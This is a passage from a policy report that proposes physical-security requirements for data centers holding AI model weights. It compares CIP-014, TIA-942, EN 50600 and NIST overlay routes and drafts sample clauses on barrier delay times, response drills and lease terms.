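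CIP-014 is closer to a system requirement than anything in the SL5 draft, because its measures have to work together. But it sets no minimum delay and doesn't expressly require the delay to exceed the response time. If a plan has a fence that delays an intruder by ten seconds and police who take twenty minutes to arrive, it includes both delay and response, and whether it passes depends on the reviewers.

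Experience with CIP-014 mostly concerns its first step, the risk assessment. In December 2022, gunfire at two North Carolina substations cut off power to about 45,000 customers, and the regulator asked NERC to examine whether the standard was adequate. NERC reported in April 2023 that the standard focused on the right kind of station and advised against a uniform minimum level of protection. But it also found that some owners had done inadequate risk assessments or hadn't justified their choices, and it proposed to tighten that requirement. There is little public evidence on whether the barriers in approved plans hold long enough, because the plans are confidential.

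Data center standards have a weakness much like the one NERC found. Under EN 50600 the owner assigns the protection classes, and under the SL5 draft the developer designates which models need protection. Either can avoid a strict rule by deciding that it doesn't apply. A delay requirement therefore has to specify which rooms it covers, for example every room where someone could obtain a usable copy of the weights.

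No delay requirement would have stopped the California gunmen, who fired from outside the fence.

### Four places to put the requirement

An owner or standards committee could write delay and response requirements into an annex to ANSI/TIA-942, the protection classes of EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237, an overlay on SP 800-53, or a private contract. The numbers in the draft wording below are only examples. An actual standard or contract would specify attackers and tools based on the threat assessment.

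| Route | Who tests | How often | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA-942 annex | A laboratory tests the barriers; a TIA-licensed certification body inspects them and times the response | At the Facilities audit and both surveillance audits | Public registry: met or not met; audit report: the minutes |
| Resistance class per protection class | A laboratory tests the products; a certification body compares them with what the builder installed | At certification, at renewal and after any change to a boundary | Certificate: which rooms comply; security concept: the resistance classes |
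| NIST overlay | An outside assessor who doesn't report to the site's security officer | Survey once a year, drills every quarter | Customers: date, scope and result; agencies entitled to the security plan: the values |
| Lease or compute contract | An assessor whom both parties approve | Before the hall enters service, then once a year | Tenant and provider: everything; other customers: date, scope and result |

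### An annex to ANSI/TIA-942

The new rule could stand beside the existing security rows:

> Every surface of a computer room, including doors, walls, floor, ceiling and ducts, shall resist tool kit E of LPS 1175 for at least 5 minutes at Rated-3 and 10 minutes at Rated-4. At Rated-4, the owner shall also show by timed drills that, on every surveyed route, responders able to stop an intruder are in position within the delay remaining after the first alarm. The certificate shall state separately whether the site meets this annex.

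The first sentence is a component requirement, and the second is the system requirement that the 2005 tables lack. The last sentence is included because a site's single rating otherwise combines security with power, cooling and cabling, so readers can't see the security result separately.

This route would reach many sites through auditors who already visit them. These auditors could easily check a door certificate, but judging a guard drill takes different skills from judging a cooling system. TIA could borrow the reviewer qualifications from CIP-014. The annex would have to be normative, and even then it would bind only owners who choose TIA's ratings. The AI addendum that TIA plans for mid-2027 would be a natural place for it, although the addendum's announced scope leaves out physical security.

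One objection to a public registry is that published delay and response times help attackers. Someone who knows that a hall resists kit E for ten minutes can bring heavier tools, and someone who knows the response time can plan to leave before responders arrive. The usual reply is to publish only whether a site meets the requirement and to give customers the times under a confidentiality agreement. CIP-014 similarly expects owners to protect sensitive information they share with outside reviewers, for example through nondisclosure agreements.

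That reply holds for the facts that matter most, which are the weakest route, the position of the sensors and the slowest response. It doesn't fully hold for the minimum delay, because anyone who buys the standard can read that a Rated-4 hall must withstand attack for ten minutes, and manufacturers advertise the ratings of their doors. An owner can exceed the minimum without saying by how much. Secrecy also has a drawback, because customers who can't see the delay times have to trust the assessor.

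### A resistance class for each protection class

The parts of EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 on buildings already deal with the boundaries of protection classes, so this route needs the least new text:

> The boundary of a space in protection class 3 against intrusion shall meet at least resistance class RC2 of EN 1627, and the boundary of a space in protection class 4 shall meet at least RC3. Walls, floors and ceilings shall resist the same tools for the same time as the doors they surround. Sensors on a class 4 boundary shall raise the alarm when an attack on the boundary begins.

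TÜV NORD's criteria require RC2 for both classes, so the new wording would raise the total for the two inner boundaries from six minutes to eight. Against an attacker with RC3 tools, only the RC3 boundary's five minutes count in full.

The wording is still a component requirement. It improves the detection of an attack on the hall but doesn't require anyone to respond. If the police need thirteen minutes, as at the worked site, an intruder may get into a fully compliant hall with eight minutes of resistance before they arrive. A committee could add a sentence requiring the owner to compare the resistance time with the response time, but a rule about guards may not belong in the parts of the series on buildings.

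Critics of tested ratings object that operators will design to the test. An operator might buy a certified door that resists the listed tools and ignore newer ones. It might also install the door in a weak wall, or rehearse only the drill the auditor always runs.

Good wording can prevent some of this. The second sentence of the clause removes the advantage of putting a strong door in a weak wall, and letting the assessor choose the route and the hour makes rehearsal less useful. Designing to a test is fine if the test resembles the attack. The objection still applies to new tools and to methods outside the test, such as explosives or a vehicle. A clause that cites "the current issue" of a test standard would keep up with revisions, but a revision could put an existing door out of compliance overnight. Citing a dated issue and reviewing it every two or three years avoids that problem, but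 the cited issue may be out of date between reviews.

### Values in a NIST overlay

An overlay can add a resistance time to PE-3(7) as supplementary guidance, the form that the SL5 draft uses for other subjects:

> **PE-3(7), guidance.** The barriers around any room where a person could obtain a usable copy of the weights hold out for at least 10 minutes against two attackers with tool kit F of LPS 1175. Only barriers attacked after the first alarm count toward the 10 minutes. **PE-6(2), values.** The type of intrusion is an attack on any part of those barriers. The response is at least four responders, able to stop the intruders, in position within 5 minutes of the alarm. **PE-6(2), guidance.** The alarm sounds when the attack begins. An assessor independent of the site's management checks the delay and response times and reports any route on which the response takes longer than the delay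 remaining after the alarm.

The barriers alone hold for ten minutes, so responders who meet the five-minute limit are in position before the intruders enter the room. The five spare minutes also allow for a late response. Two F5 barriers in a row can satisfy the first paragraph.

The overlay itself has to specify the number, rather than leave a blank for each organization to fill in. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets organizations choose any values it doesn't assign, which is reasonable for a first version but makes two "SL5" sites hard to compare.

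One well-written paragraph of requirements could be used in several documents. The Foundation for American Innovation also favors overlays and warns that without them, developers have to improvise their own sets of controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect against organized criminals and insiders. RAND designed these controls to be introduced within six to twelve months, a schedule that a rated door or a better sensor would fit more easily than a rebuilt wall.

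Critics may object that an overlay full of numbers is falsely precise. A laboratory tests one specimen with one team, and a real intruder may be faster. A quarterly drill gives only four response times a year, which is little evidence about rare events. The probability of interruption looks even more exact, but it depends on guesses about how much the delay and response times vary.

The requirement should include only measured quantities, such as delay test results and response times from actual drills, and leave probabilities to the owner's internal analysis. This works well for doors and guards, but less well for an old concrete wall whose delay value comes from a published table. The assessor should mark such values as estimates. Even a rough estimate in minutes is more useful than a phrase like "robust barriers", because a second assessor can check it and find it wrong. Meeting the requirement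 does not guarantee the outcome of a particular attack.

The pass mark also needs to allow for chance failures. A good site whose responders arrive in time in 95% of drills would still have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten drills. A rule that withdraws a certificate after one failure would punish many good sites and give every site a reason to run easy drills. A better rule would require a correction, a repeat drill and a record of the failed result.

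### A clause in a lease or compute contract

A developer about to rent a hall doesn't have to wait for a committee. It can put the requirement in the lease:

> Before the hall enters service, and every 12 months after that, an assessor whom both parties approve shall survey the routes to the hall and to its power and cooling plant. The assessor shall run at least ten response drills without warning the responders, at least three of them at night or on a weekend. On every route, responders able to stop an intruder shall be in position at least 60 seconds before the delay remaining at the first alarm has run out. If a drill fails, the provider shall post guards on that route within 24 hours, correct the cause within 60 days and repeat the drill. The provider shall tell the tenant about any change to a fence, wall, door, access road or guard contract. Rent starts when the hall first passes.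 Both parties shall keep the results confidential.

The test before the hall enters service can catch faults that operators might otherwise find too late. Some operators told the Security Industry Association that they discovered important components were missing or wrongly installed only after the warranty had expired, when they had little chance of recovering the cost. Others said the perimeter systems weren't working when the data center opened, so they had to use temporary measures. The association has a commercial interest because it represents companies that sell security equipment, but a buyer can easily check for missing parts and dead sensors. Linking the first rent payment to the test gives the provider a reason to find these faults early.

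A tenant who rents a whole hall has enough bargaining power to ask for this clause. A customer who rents processor time in a shared cloud usually doesn't, and the provider can't disclose every detail of a building to thousands of customers. That customer could ask for a short statement from the assessor with the date, the halls covered, the type of attacker assumed and the result. If the cloud provider is also a tenant, it needs the same clause in its lease, because otherwise it will promise something only its landlord can deliver.

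The clause above sets a limit on the time margin, which the operator can meet at most sites without controlling the police. If police response gets slower, the operator can detect intruders earlier, add barriers or pay for responders on site. The most common objection to a response clause is that the operator can't order the police to come faster, and no police force will sign a private lease. That is correct, and it would defeat a clause promising that the police arrive within five minutes.

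Meeting the clause becomes expensive at a remote campus. At the site in the worked example, an intruder needs seven and a half minutes after the fence alarm. If the police response took thirteen minutes, the provider would have to add five and a half minutes of delay to match it, and another minute to satisfy the clause. On-site guards who can legally stop an intruder may cost less over time. Where neither is feasible, the provider should refuse the clause, so that the tenant learns before moving in that the provider can't meet it. The police may also refuse to take part in drills, especially unannounced ones. In that case the assessor has to combine dispatch records with a timed drive from the gate to the hall, and should note in the result that nobody tested the whole response.

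Developers in a hurry will worry more about cost and build speed. A rated wall takes money and planning, and a month's delay to a training cluster can cost more than the wall. Some measures avoid much of this expense and delay. A vibration sensor or a better camera can raise the alarm earlier without structural work, and a revised guard post can shorten the response within a week. Guo and Tomlinson argue that including security from the beginning lowers the cost of later corrections. They are writing about computing, but the argument applies at least as well to new buildings.

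This reply holds for a hall that is still being designed. It is much weaker for one under construction, where a new wall specification can delay several trades at once. In that case, the contract could allow guards at the weak routes until a set date, by which the permanent barrier must be in place. The developer should also compare quotes for barriers, sensors and guards, since the cheapest way to gain a minute will differ from site to site. If the provider offers a lower rent in return for dropping the clause, the developer can compare the saving with the value of the hardware and weights it plans to keep there.
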